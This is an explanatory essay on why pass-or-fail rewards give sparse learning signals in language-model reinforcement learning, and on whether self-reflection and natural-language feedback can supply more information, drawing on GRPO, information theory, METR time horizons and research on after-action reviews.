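# Self-reflection and natural-language feedback as an answer to sparse rewards in training AI

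## Outcome rewards and the argument from information per episode

A large language model is a neural network that produces text, and companies usually train one in two main stages. First the network learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of writing. Then, in reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and a program or another model scores the results. The score is often just a pass or fail, even when the attempt ran to tens of thousands of words, and researchers call a reward that arrives so rarely "sparse". Two proposed remedies, self-reflection and natural-language feedback, give training more to draw on than the score. With self-reflection, the model writes a diagnosis of its own attempt after learning how it turned out. With natural-language feedback, it receives text about the attempt, such as an error message or a user's correction.

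In 2025, several writers argued that one score at the end of a very long attempt carries so little information that training on long tasks must become extremely expensive. Much of the interest in these remedies comes from that argument, which depends on what each stage of training does with a piece of text.

### From predicting text to attempting tasks

Models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the network learns to predict the next token. At every position in a passage, it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary (about 50,000 tokens for GPT-3). The training software computes a loss of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. It then adjusts the network's weights, which are its internal numbers, so that p would be slightly higher next time. If the passage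 reads "Paris is the capital of France" and the network gave "France" a tiny probability, the loss and the correction are both large. Every token in the passage provides a correction based on the right answer.

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, and reinforcement learning then trains it to carry out tasks. One complete attempt at a task, from the instruction to the final result, is called an episode or rollout, and the probability that an attempt succeeds is the pass rate. At the end of the episode, a program checks the result, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or by running code against tests, and returns a single number called the outcome reward. Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, wrote in a review of 2025 that training on such checkable rewards had become the major new stage that year (quoted in Willison, 2025).

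*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one such run in unusual detail. The Chinese company DeepSeek took a pretrained model, skipped the usual step of training it to imitate worked solutions, and rewarded it for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning and answer inside the required tags. DeepSeek did not score the reasoning itself. Training lasted 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question. Attempts could run to 32,768 tokens for most of training and to 65,536 towards the end. The pass rate on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This gain shows that the method works, which any argument about its inefficiency has to take into account.

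### How GRPO turns scores into learning

DeepSeek's algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which Shao and colleagues had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). One round goes like this:

1. The current model answers the same question several times. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model in the run above, made 16 attempts per question; the original GRPO experiment used 64.
2. A checker gives each attempt a reward r, say 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
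3. The software subtracts the group's average reward from each r and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the attempt's advantage: A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.
4. Every token of an attempt receives that attempt's advantage. If A is positive, the update makes each of those tokens more probable in its context. If A is negative, it makes them less probable.
5. Two brakes limit the change: a cap on how strongly one update can shift a probability, and a penalty (the KL term) for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

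Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Each rare success is therefore reinforced more strongly than each common failure is discouraged.

Step 4 is the crude part. GRPO assigns one value to the whole completion, as Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. A correct solution may contain three false starts before the good idea, and GRPO reinforces the false starts as strongly as the idea. Working out which steps caused the result is called credit assignment, and GRPO relies on averaging to do it. Over many thousands of attempts, helpful steps turn up more often in successes than in failures, and the effects of the other steps should roughly cancel. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to estimate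 at each token how well the attempt is going. Shao and colleagues dropped that network because it is typically about as large as the model itself. They also noted that when only the last token receives a score, it is hard to train accurate estimates for all the tokens before it.

Now suppose all eight attempts fail. Every reward is 0, the mean is 0, every difference from the mean is 0, and so is the standard deviation. The formula gives 0/0. Standard implementations then set the advantage to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains, and the group produces no reward-driven update at all. Scoring failures as −1 changes nothing, since the mean drops to −1 with them. Eight long attempts, whatever they contained, teach the model nothing. (A group in which all eight succeed has the same defect, but there the model has less left to learn.)

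*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) checked this on 190 mathematics problems that a small model had solved either every time or never in 512 tries. The advantage vanished, and the penalty for drifting from the reference model dominated the remaining update.

Groups that carry no gradient can be common. In one training run in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026), they made up 85% of groups at the worst point, and the model effectively stopped learning. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared checkpoints from two variants of GRPO and found that the share of problems with no correct attempt correlated strongly with worse relative performance (r = −0.86). Even a correlation this strong is limited evidence of cause, because a weak model will fail more problems outright whatever made it weak.

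A partial fix is to discard groups with uniform results and keep sampling until the batch is full of mixed ones. In *DAPO* (2025), Yu and colleagues at ByteDance and Tsinghua University report that adding this step, the last of several changes, raised their model's score on AIME from 42% to 50%. But the model learns nothing from the discarded failures, which still took compute to generate. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that, with a fixed number of attempts per problem, the hardest problems are the most likely to drop out, so training drifts towards problems of middling difficulty. The hardest problems matter most if the aim is to teach the model something it cannot yet do.

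### The argument from information per episode

The wasted group is a problem with one algorithm, and a different algorithm might fix it. The argument from information per episode is broader because it concerns how much any learner could get from a pass-or-fail result, whatever its update rule.

The idea predates today's language models. At the NeurIPS conference in 2016, as Lambert recounts, the AI researcher Yann LeCun first showed a slide comparing intelligence to a cake. In the version of the slides from LeCun (2017), reinforcement learning is the cherry, with a few bits of information for some samples. Learning from human-supplied labels is the icing, at 10 to 10,000 bits per sample. Predicting any part of the input from any other part is the cake itself, at millions of bits, though LeCun added that those bits are unreliable. (A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question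 when both answers are equally likely.)

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, applied this kind of accounting to current models in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). Laid out premise by premise, the argument runs:

- A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit.
- Longer tasks need longer episodes, and the bit arrives only at the end.
- Learning is limited by the information received.
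- So the computing needed per unit of learning grows with the length of the task.

The first premise is mathematical, and the second is an empirical claim that is mostly safe, although the number of tokens a given task needs is not fixed. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that scoring about 27% on its FrontierMath benchmark took roughly 43 million output tokens with an OpenAI model from April 2025 and about 5 million with one from December. Developers then move on to harder tasks, and the episodes grow again. The argument depends most on the third premise, where it is easy to mistake the information in the reward for the information in the episode.

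Ord starts with pretraining, where picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, the most a model could gain per token. Knowing how common each token is lowers this to about 11 bits. Once a model has learned most of the patterns in ordinary text, the next token is fairly predictable, and Ord estimates that it supplies about 3 bits. As a check, he divides GPT-4's storage (about 3 × 10¹³ bits for roughly 10¹² parameters) by its roughly 10¹³ training tokens, and also gets about 3 bits per token. Ord more or less admits that the match is a little lucky, but the order of magnitude seems right.

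Ord puts the length of a reinforcement learning episode on reasoning problems at more than 10,000 tokens. DeepSeek's first reasoning model used about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem, and the May 2025 version used about 23,000. An outcome reward provides at most one bit per episode, which is less than 0.0001 bits per token at these lengths.

Outcome rewards provide even less information per token on long agent tasks, where a model works with software tools over many steps. METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete, allowed OpenAI's o3 model some 16 million tokens per task, counting both what it read and what it wrote. With that budget, o3 succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person an hour and a half. Ord guesses that around a million of those tokens were output, which gives less than one bit of information per million tokens generated. For the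 same amount of computing, that is on the order of a million times less information than pretraining provides. Ord extends the argument to projects that last weeks, citing the writer Steve Newman's point that learning one bit per month is a slow way to make progress.

*LoRA Without Regret*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines of how much of a network has to change during training, independently supports the count. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. If reinforcement learning delivers about one bit per episode, a tiny add-on should have room for everything the model learns. On a standard set of mathematics problems, the company trained on about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, or at most 320,000 bits. The smallest possible add-on to the 8-billion-parameter model has about 3 million parameters, and training it matched the results of training the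 full network.

This fits the first half of Ord's argument very well, but it fits the conclusion less well. By the same count, the whole DeepSeek-R1-Zero run supplied about 5.3 million bits, one per episode, which is well under a megabyte. During the run, the model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. So a small amount of information can evidently improve performance a great deal, at least in a model that already knows a lot of mathematics.

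Ord is careful about this, and the essay lists several reasons to discount the figures:

- They are ceilings. A higher ceiling in pretraining does not guarantee that the model learns more from it.
- A task can give partial credit. A reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones.
- Bits differ in value. Whether the task succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, whereas the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board is worth very little.

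Ord still thinks a factor of a million probably matters in practice, and he suspects that it makes a model's improvements narrower. Reinforcement learning can take a model very far in the areas it trains on (DeepMind's Go program became superhuman), while pretraining improved thousands of skills that nobody had targeted. On this view, the more developers rely on outcome rewards, the fewer unplanned abilities they should expect. Ord offers this as a hypothesis, and the bit count alone cannot establish it.

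How much compute reinforcement learning needs in practice is a separate question that has to be measured. In a later essay, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), Ord estimated the slopes from OpenAI's published charts. Letting a model think 100 times longer raised AIME scores from about 20% to 80%. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute raised them only from about 33% to 66%, so matching the gain from longer thinking would take about a 10,000-fold increase. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that these slopes come from a handful of points on charts whose axes lack numbers, and that better algorithms change the slope. In one comparison, at much smaller scale, an improved method had more than twice the slope of GRPO. Even if Ord's reading is right, poor returns on mathematics problems do not show that too little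 information per episode is the cause. The 10,000-fold figure is probably best treated as a rough description of two early OpenAI models.

### What the pass rate does to the bit

One bit per episode is the best case. Ord mentions in a footnote that a pass-or-fail result carries a full bit only when the model succeeds half the time. Dwarkesh Patel, in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, the interview programme Patel hosts, makes this the centre of the argument. Patel splits the efficiency of learning into two factors:

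Bits per FLOP = samples per FLOP × bits per sample

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, the usual unit for measuring computation. Ord's token counts concern the first factor, because long episodes yield few samples per FLOP. The second factor depends on the pass rate p.

In supervised learning, where the training data contain the right answer, a sample can teach up to −log p bits. The less likely the model was to produce the answer, the more it learns from seeing it. In reinforcement learning the model finds out only whether its own answer was right, and the most it can learn is the entropy of that result:

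H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

With logarithms to base 2, the numbers come out as follows.

| Pass rate | Supervised learning, bits per sample | Reinforcement learning, bits per sample | Chance of at least one success in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | over 99% |
| 1% | 6.6 | about 0.08 | about 8% |
| 0.1% | 10.0 | about 0.011 | about 0.8% |

In the middle row, where the pass rate is 1%, a success carries 6.6 bits because it is so unlikely, but it comes only once in a hundred attempts. A failure, which is the expected result, carries about 0.014 bits. The average is 0.08 bits per attempt.

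The last column follows from the formula 1 − (1 − p)^G, the chance of at least one success in G independent attempts, which *ContextRL* (2026) uses to describe the same bottleneck. Eight failures at a 1% pass rate in principle carry a little over a tenth of a bit of information, but GRPO uses none of it because it learns only from differences within the group. About 92% of groups of eight at this pass rate contain no success and so give GRPO nothing to learn from. Larger groups help but take more compute. At the same pass rate, 16 attempts include a success about 15% of the time, and 64 attempts about 47%.

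Multiplying Patel's two factors gives a considerably lower ceiling on information per token than Ord's headline numbers. With episodes of 10,000 tokens and a pass rate of 1%, the ceiling is about one bit per 125,000 tokens. With episodes of a million tokens and a pass rate of 0.1%, it is about one bit per 90 million tokens.

Patel adds that the usual way of plotting the comparison makes reinforcement learning look better than it should. When the pass rate is plotted evenly from 0 to 100%, reinforcement learning does better than supervised learning over the upper half of the range. But raising the pass rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 tends to take about as much computing as raising it from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. On a logarithmic scale, which gives these steps equal width, outcome rewards are competitive only in a small region at the end, when the model is already fairly good. Below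 that region the updates are also very noisy, because most batches contain no success, and when one does occur, it shifts the model strongly toward whatever that attempt happened to do.

This explains much of what practitioners do. They pretrain first, so that the pass rate is reasonably high before reinforcement learning begins. They order tasks by difficulty. In games, they let a program play against copies of itself, which keeps its chance of winning near one half. Patel also uses it to explain the common complaint that reinforcement learning only brings out abilities the pretrained model already had: if the pass rate starts near zero, the model has almost nothing to learn from.

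This argument does not prove that long tasks are out of reach, for two reasons. First, the supervised column applies only if someone has the right answer to show the model. A month-long software project may have no such answer, or only one, in which case the 6.6 bits per sample describes data that nobody has. Second, Patel concedes that the bits from outcome rewards are more valuable, because they concern the work people want done, whereas pretraining teaches what the internet looks like. He argues, however, that these bits are still available only in that narrow range of pass rates. Beren Millidge, in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), accepts the bit count and uses this difference in value as the main explanation of why the method succeeds.

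### What a person would do with a failed attempt

Both calculations count only the final result. Patel is uneasy about this and gives the example of an entrepreneur starting another company, who learned an enormous amount from her last one, though very little of it came from the single bit of whether the business survived.

Patel put the same case to Karpathy in an October 2025 interview, *AGI is still a decade away*. Part of Karpathy's complaint about reinforcement learning is the same as Ord's. The model does a great deal of work and gets one number, which training spreads over every token. Karpathy calls this "sucking supervision through a straw". He also objects that if three attempts out of a hundred reach the right answer, training reinforces everything in those three, including the wrong turns. He says a person would not make hundreds of attempts, and after finding a solution would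 review which parts went well and which did not, and think about what to do differently.

Karpathy had already sketched a way to build this in a July 2025 post. *Missing learning loop for LLMs* (2025), a machine-assisted summary on a blog, outlines the method. The model attempts a task a few times, then is shown its attempts and their results and prompted to work out explicit lessons. These lessons are stored for the model to consult on later tasks, much like additions to its standing instructions. Over time, further training moves them into the weights, so the model no longer needs to read them. The summary quotes him as expecting "significantly more bits of supervision" per rollout from such a review stage.

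In October he was more guarded. He told Patel that papers along these lines were appearing, but that he had not seen anyone show convincingly that the idea worked at the scale of a leading laboratory. He also had separate worries about models that grade or train on their own output. Still, the proposal gives a reason to doubt the third premise. A one-bit reward can teach at most one bit, but a million-token episode also contains the model's plans, the commands it ran, the errors that came back and the point at which things went wrong. If a model can learn from reading that record, the length of an episode is not purely a disadvantage, because a longer attempt also gives the model more to review.

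## Where the additional lessons of an episode come from

The one-bit limit applies to the pass-or-fail reward, not to the rest of the episode. Let W stand for whatever the model does not know about its environment (how a software library behaves, say, or what the user wants), K for what it already knows, T for the transcript of the attempt and r for the result. Information theory calls the amount that one quantity reveals about another their mutual information, written I. The information in an episode then splits into two parts:

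I(W; T, r | K) = I(W; T | K) + I(W; r | T, K)

The last term is the information the result adds for a learner that has already read the transcript, and it is at most one bit. The term before it can be much larger and can grow as the attempt gets longer. Ord and Patel calculated the information available to a learner that uses only r.

A learner that sees only a binary reward misses much of what an episode could teach it. *STRIDE* (2026), which proposes written feedback on each reasoning step, points out that such a reward gives the same number to a wide range of attempts. A program that misreads the specification and a program with one wrong index both get a 0, although they need different repairs.

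### Observations, outside feedback and unused knowledge

The tool outputs, file contents and error messages in the transcript come from the environment. The model receives them whether or not the attempt succeeds, and it already uses them during the attempt, when it reads an error and tries something else. But once the episode ends, GRPO has no step for working out what an error message implied.

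Feedback from a user, a test suite or an expert can add information that the transcript lacks. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*. They asked a model for a Python function returning all numbers from 1 to n, and it wrote one that included n. The feedback was "Don't include n." Because the request was ambiguous, the model could have studied its answer at length without discovering what the user wanted.

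The remaining source is knowledge that the model has but did not apply. For example, a model may divide by a quantity that can be zero, even though it could explain the danger if asked. Pointing out the mistake teaches it nothing new about the world, but can still improve its next attempt considerably. Self-critique, in which the model judges its answer without new evidence, relies entirely on this source. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of methods that use language as feedback, notes that when an error comes from a gap in the model's knowledge, the model cannot find the missing fact by reflecting. Self-critique also tends to fail when the critic has the same blind spots as the writer, which is hard to avoid when they are the same model. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) found that models asked to revise their own output without any other information behaved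 much as if they were generating a fresh answer.

In practice, the lessons come from a mix of these sources. A model that knows no programming can learn little from an error message, and a good diagnosis usually combines the message with a lot of background knowledge.

### The data-processing inequality

A theorem limits what any review can add. Suppose someone computes Z from Y and has no other access to X. The data-processing inequality then states that

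I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Z cannot reveal more about X than Y did. Sharpening a blurred photograph of a number plate may make it easier to read, but it cannot recover a digit that the blur removed completely. For a reflection L, which the model writes from the transcript, the result and its prior knowledge, the inequality becomes

I(W; L) ≤ I(W; T, r, K)

So reflection extracts information about the environment but does not create it. Writing ten reflections and keeping the one that sounds best does not change this, because the random choices a model makes while generating text have no connection to W. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) makes the same point about training data that models write for themselves. The inequality applies to an "information-closed" procedure, which receives nothing further from outside. A procedure that runs a test or asks a user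 is no longer closed. If a reflection leads the model to try an experiment, the model may well learn something new, but it learns it from the experiment.

The theorem is less restrictive in practice because Shannon's definition of information assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, so by that definition a list of best moves adds nothing to the rulebook, but any actual player would learn a lot from it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a measure of what a learner with limited computation can get out of data, and by that measure computation can create useful information. A model that spends an hour working out why its proof failed may therefore learn a lesson it could not have used before, even though the transcript and its prior knowledge already implied it. It still cannot work out facts about the environment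 that neither of them implies.

Real models also fall short of the ceiling. *Feedback Friction* (2025) compared three kinds of feedback on wrong answers: a bare statement that the answer was wrong, an explanation the model wrote after seeing the correct answer (and the worked solution, if there was one), and an explanation from a stronger model that saw the same material. The models struggled to make full use of the feedback. Even when a reflection contains the right lesson, the model can fail to apply it in the next attempt.

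### A crashed program and a failed company

Hübotter and colleagues include a typical message from their coding environment. It shows a division by zero at line 73 of a function called separateSquares, along with the last input the program received. The name matches an exercise on the coding site LeetCode, where the task is to find the horizontal line that cuts the total area of some squares in half. In the failing input, one square covers heights 23 to 24 and the other covers heights 30 to 32. The total width is zero between them, so the program probably crashed when it divided by the width at a height in that gap.

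If the program has 128 lines and each was equally likely to be the one that crashed, the line number alone gives 7 bits of information about where it crashed, while the word "fail" gives none. The mistake may be in an earlier line that computed the zero wrongly, but the model can easily check its diagnosis by changing the code and running the same input again.

Now take a company that closes after three years. Perhaps the price was too high, or the founders hired too fast, or the market was too small. Suppose any of these would have made failure almost certain. Bayes' rule gives the odds between two explanations, A and B, after the event:

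P(A | failure) / P(B | failure) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(failure | A) / P(failure | B)]

If both explanations predicted failure with a probability of 95%, the last factor is 1 and the odds don't change. A founder who writes down twenty lessons instead of three has more possible explanations to consider, but no additional evidence for any of them.

The company's records help with some of this. If customers on a discount left as fast as everyone else, the price explanation looks weaker. The founders may also learn plenty about smaller matters, such as which supplier was unreliable. But the records contain no direct evidence of what would have happened with slower hiring, and nobody can rerun the three years to find out.

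In a month-long software project, compiler errors resemble the first situation, and the choice of architecture in week one resembles the second. A model reviewing the project can therefore establish less about the decisions that mattered most than the length of the transcript suggests.

One sensible response is to treat each lesson as a guess until it has been tested. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) does this with an algorithm called TRACE, which extracts a possible constraint from the feedback and tests it before relying on it. In a film-recommendation task, one version of TRACE succeeded 73% of the time when allowed 20 evaluated outputs, and 86% with 60. The best results from competing prompting methods were 42% and 48%. TRACE also performed better with deliberately corrupted constraints than a method that only accumulated them, provided that its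 detector for false ones was reliable. These were small controlled environments where a constraint could be tested with almost no effort, whereas the founders had no such easy way to test their lessons.

### A formal theory of language feedback

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) works out mathematically, for a simple setting, how much faster an agent can learn from text than from a score. In each round, the agent takes an action and receives text from the environment, but it never sees the reward the action earns. The agent considers a set of hypotheses, each a written description of the problem that is complete enough to determine the reward and feedback for every action. In a recommendation task, a hypothesis might describe one user's taste in films.

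The guarantees rest on these assumptions:

- The true hypothesis is in the set, and the agent can work out from any hypothesis how well each action would do.
- The agent has a verifier that scores how badly a hypothesis conflicts with the feedback on an action.
- The feedback is unbiased. On average, no hypothesis fits it better than the true one.

Like a unit test in software, the verifier can rule out a hypothesis that the feedback contradicts, but it cannot prove that a surviving hypothesis is true. In the example of the failed company, most of the explanations would survive. The last assumption is hard to meet outside the laboratory, where users often misdiagnose their own problems. It would not hold for an expert with a consistent but mistaken theory.

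Xu and colleagues measure the difficulty of a problem with what they call the transfer eluder dimension. This is roughly the length of the longest sequence of actions in which each action's reward could still be uncertain after the agent has had feedback on all the earlier ones. The dimension is small when each piece of feedback removes much of the uncertainty about rewards, and infinite when the feedback is random text.

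The main example is a problem with L reasoning steps, each with n options, where only one full sequence is correct. The table gives the order of magnitude of the difficulty and includes a worked case with 10 options and 20 steps.

| Feedback after each attempt | Difficulty grows as | 10 options, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Whether all steps are correct | n to the power L | 10²⁰ |
| Position of the first wrong step | n × L | 200 |
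| Correction of the first wrong step | L | 20 |
| The full correct solution | constant | 1 |

The one-bit limit explains little of the enormous gap between the first two rows. A learner that guesses at random gets the first step wrong 90% of the time, so the position of the first error is fairly predictable and carries only about half a bit. The full solution contains about 66 bits (20 × log₂ 10), so the learner needs somewhat more than a hundred attempts. The pass-or-fail result carries far less information, about 7 × 10⁻¹⁹ bits, because at a pass rate of 1 in 10²⁰ the learner almost always fails. This again implies roughly 10²⁰ attempts. If passing and failing were equally likely, the result would carry one bit per attempt, which would be ample. Patel's point about the pass rate therefore explains more of the gap than Ord's point about the length of the episode.

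A pretrained model does not guess at random, of course. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes all 20 steps in about 12% of attempts, and outcome rewards work tolerably well. With 200 steps at the same reliability, the pass rate drops below one in a billion. So the exponential gap matters little on short problems for a competent model and returns on long ones, at least when a single mistake is fatal. (Agents that notice and repair their own mistakes are in a better position than this calculation implies.)

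Xu and colleagues also prove, more generally, that if the verifier can detect every difference between hypotheses that affects the reward, learning from the feedback is no harder, by their measure, than learning from the reward itself. They then give an algorithm, HELiX, and bound its regret, the total reward it misses compared with always taking the best action. Over T rounds, the regret grows no faster than about T^(3/4) times the square root of the transfer eluder dimension, with a further factor that depends on the number of distinct hypotheses. Since T^(3/4) grows more slowly than T, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero when that dimension is finite.

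The practical version of HELiX prompts a language model to generate several hypotheses that fit the feedback so far and the best action under each. It then scores every action under every hypothesis. If one action is best under all of them, the agent takes it. Otherwise the agent takes the action with the highest single score, which tends to be informative even when it turns out badly. In Battleship and Minesweeper, this method collected more reward than a model that formed one hypothesis and acted on it immediately.

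None of this changes the model's weights. The agent keeps the feedback in its prompt, and the theory covers repeated single actions, not long projects. Xu and colleagues also say it is uncertain how well current models can propose plausible hypotheses from a history of events, and reflection depends on that ability. Theories of training on feedback need their own assumption. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) assumes that a model that has seen the feedback performs at least as well as the same model without it. That seems safe when the feedback is a compiler error, but less safe when it is a confident paragraph about why a company failed.

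### Whether bits measure learning

In the July 2026 essay, Beren Millidge accepts Ord's bit count but questions the unit of measurement. Millidge starts from the observation that reinforcement learning can noticeably improve a language model within ten training steps, whereas ten steps of pretraining achieve essentially nothing. The bit count makes this difference hard to explain.

Millidge's explanation is that the bits serve different objectives. Pretraining teaches a model to predict every token, and most tokens have little bearing on whether a task succeeds. An outcome reward measures only success. Reinforcement learning therefore gets few bits with a high signal-to-noise ratio, while the relevant bits in pretraining are mixed with many irrelevant ones. As evidence, Millidge cites the common experience that fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts does worse than reinforcement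 learning, even though fine-tuning has a target at every token and should do much better if bits per token determined the result.

This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. The model wrote the successful attempts itself and a checker selected them, so by the data-processing inequality, they carry no more information about the task than the model, its observations and the checker's verdicts already did. Fine-tuning on them gives a denser signal only in the sense that there are more targets to train on.

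The two updates are also more alike than the words "dense" and "sparse" suggest. With rewards of 1 and 0 and no subtraction of the group average, a basic reinforcement learning step and fine-tuning on fresh successes both raise the log-probability of every token in the successful attempts and ignore the failures. Subtracting the average makes the reinforcement learning step use the failures too, so the effects on habits common to successes and failures roughly cancel. Fine-tuning on successes alone reinforces whatever habits those few successes happen to share. Millidge is probably right that noise matters, but comparison with failures seems to explain the difference better than the number of targets does.

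Millidge also keeps the bit count. On this account, reinforcement learning can only make changes that lie a few bits away from what the model already does, so it could not teach a model a language from scratch. Developers therefore add "mid-training", a stage of further next-token prediction on examples that resemble the target tasks, so that reinforcement learning has only a small change left to make.

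The number of bits a reflection can carry doesn't measure how much useful information it contains. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) calculates that a score from 1 to 10 carries at most 3.3 bits, while 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000 could carry about 17,600. The arithmetic is correct, but the same number of tokens of gibberish would have the same capacity. If one sentence in a review would have changed the result, the learner needs that sentence, and the rest may only add noise.

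### METR's time horizons

Progress on longer tasks has not slowed, as it should have by now if outcome rewards made long tasks impractical to learn. METR tracks a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in hours of expert human work, that it expects the model to complete half the time. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, gives METR's latest results. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete doubles about every 3.6 months.

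That is roughly a tenfold increase per year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, had already measured growth at about that rate and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of compute spending. The slowdown had not happened by November.

The trend is more robust than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the earlier data to include the uncertainty in human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If anything,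 this makes the recent growth in long time horizons more impressive.

This counts against the prediction that long tasks would stay out of reach. It is much weaker evidence that the training was cheap, since developers may have paid the higher cost. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes six runs per task, on self-contained software problems that a program can score. The results cannot show which method was responsible, because METR tests finished models. Between one model and the next, a developer may change the pretraining data, the network size, the amount of reinforcement learning and the tools, and the score reflects all of these changes.

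The horizon counts human hours, so it doesn't measure episode length either. Agents typically finish several times faster than people, partly because they take fewer steps. A task that takes a person a week may need a much shorter episode than that suggests.

Even evaluators with unusual access cannot publish enough to settle the matter. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this protected information that could speed up other developers.

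Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found the acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can easily check answers and developers have concentrated their reinforcement learning. Models do worse on work that needs judgement. Faisal also reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of them good enough to use. Both findings fit the view that checkable rewards drove the growth. But programming is also the field where the environment returns the most text, from compilers, tests and crash reports. Even if reinforcement learning produced the whole trend, the chart would not show how much came from the scores and how much from the messages. Measuring that takes pairs of training runs with the same starting model, tasks and compute, where only one of the learners can use the text.

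## How much people learn from reviewing one failure

Much of the appeal of training on reviews comes from comparing AI with people, such as Patel's entrepreneur, who learned far more from her last company than whether it survived. The example doesn't show that her lessons are correct or that they make her next company more likely to succeed. Psychologists have measured how reviews affect later performance, mostly on short tasks, and economists have compared founders who failed before with first-time founders.

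### Debriefs and after-action reviews

The US Army has used after-action reviews, or debriefs, for decades, and hospitals and airlines have adopted them. After an exercise, the participants discuss what they expected to happen, what happened, why, and what to change next time.

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (2013), pooled 46 samples that compared performance with and without a debrief. On average, debriefing raised performance by about two-thirds of a standard deviation (d = 0.67). Without three samples that had very large effects, the average is 0.54. The paper describes 0.67 as a 25% improvement. This probably means a gain of 25 percentile points rather than a 25% higher score, because the paper's percentages match gains in rank. A middling performer would move from the 50th percentile to about the 75th.

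The effect is large for debriefs that lasted 18 minutes on average. Some of it may come from how researchers measured performance, since studies with subjective ratings found an average effect of 1.07 and studies with objective measures found 0.58. Many of the studies also did not assign people to debriefs at random.

Keiser and Arthur's *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* (2021) combined 61 studies covering 915 teams and 3,499 individuals and found a larger effect, 0.79. That figure includes training outcomes besides task performance, such as what participants knew and how confident they felt. QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a research summary for child welfare agencies, lists some of the tasks: simulated resuscitation of newborns, soldiers' navigation missions, business decision exercises, a day's production in a factory, and practice conversations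 with patients about suicidal thoughts.

Both meta-analyses found that reviews work better when their focus matches the participants, such as when a team reviews its performance as a team. They agree less about who should lead. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found an effect of 0.75 with a facilitator and 0.25 without, but only two samples had no facilitator. Keiser and Arthur found that reviews led by the participants worked best for teams, or when there was an objective record such as a video. QIC-WD reports that an expert leader helped individuals reviewing their own performance, and that the recording mattered less when an expert led.

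In all of these arrangements, something other than the person's own memory contributes to the review, whether teammates, a video or an expert. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli required this. Their definition of a debrief excludes solitary reflection, such as keeping a diary, so their average does not show what people gain by thinking over a failure alone. The results therefore support reviews with outside feedback much more than they support self-critique. (A model rereading its transcript at least has an exact record of what it did, which a person without a video lacks.)

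The tasks were also unusually good for learning. Forty of the 46 samples used simulations, and participants had about three debriefs on average. A team that practises resuscitation, reviews it and practises again quickly finds out whether it correctly identified what went wrong. The benefit is probably not confined to simulators, since the six samples from real settings had an average effect of 0.56. But those reviews also concerned specific episodes of work.

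Less is known about whether the lessons last. In *After-Action Reviews and Long-Term Performance*, Muñoz, Cortéz and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned students to a review or an unrelated reading task after practice sessions in a simulated burning building. Students in the review group spent ten minutes answering set questions about what they had intended, what had happened and which actions had helped or hurt. About 12 weeks later, 84 of the students returned for a similar scenario set in a hotel. The review group had lost slightly more of their skill than the others and regained it slightly faster, but neither difference was statistically significant. Muñoz and colleagues consider only one earlier study a clean test. It involved anaesthetists and found a gain of 3.5% after six to nine months.

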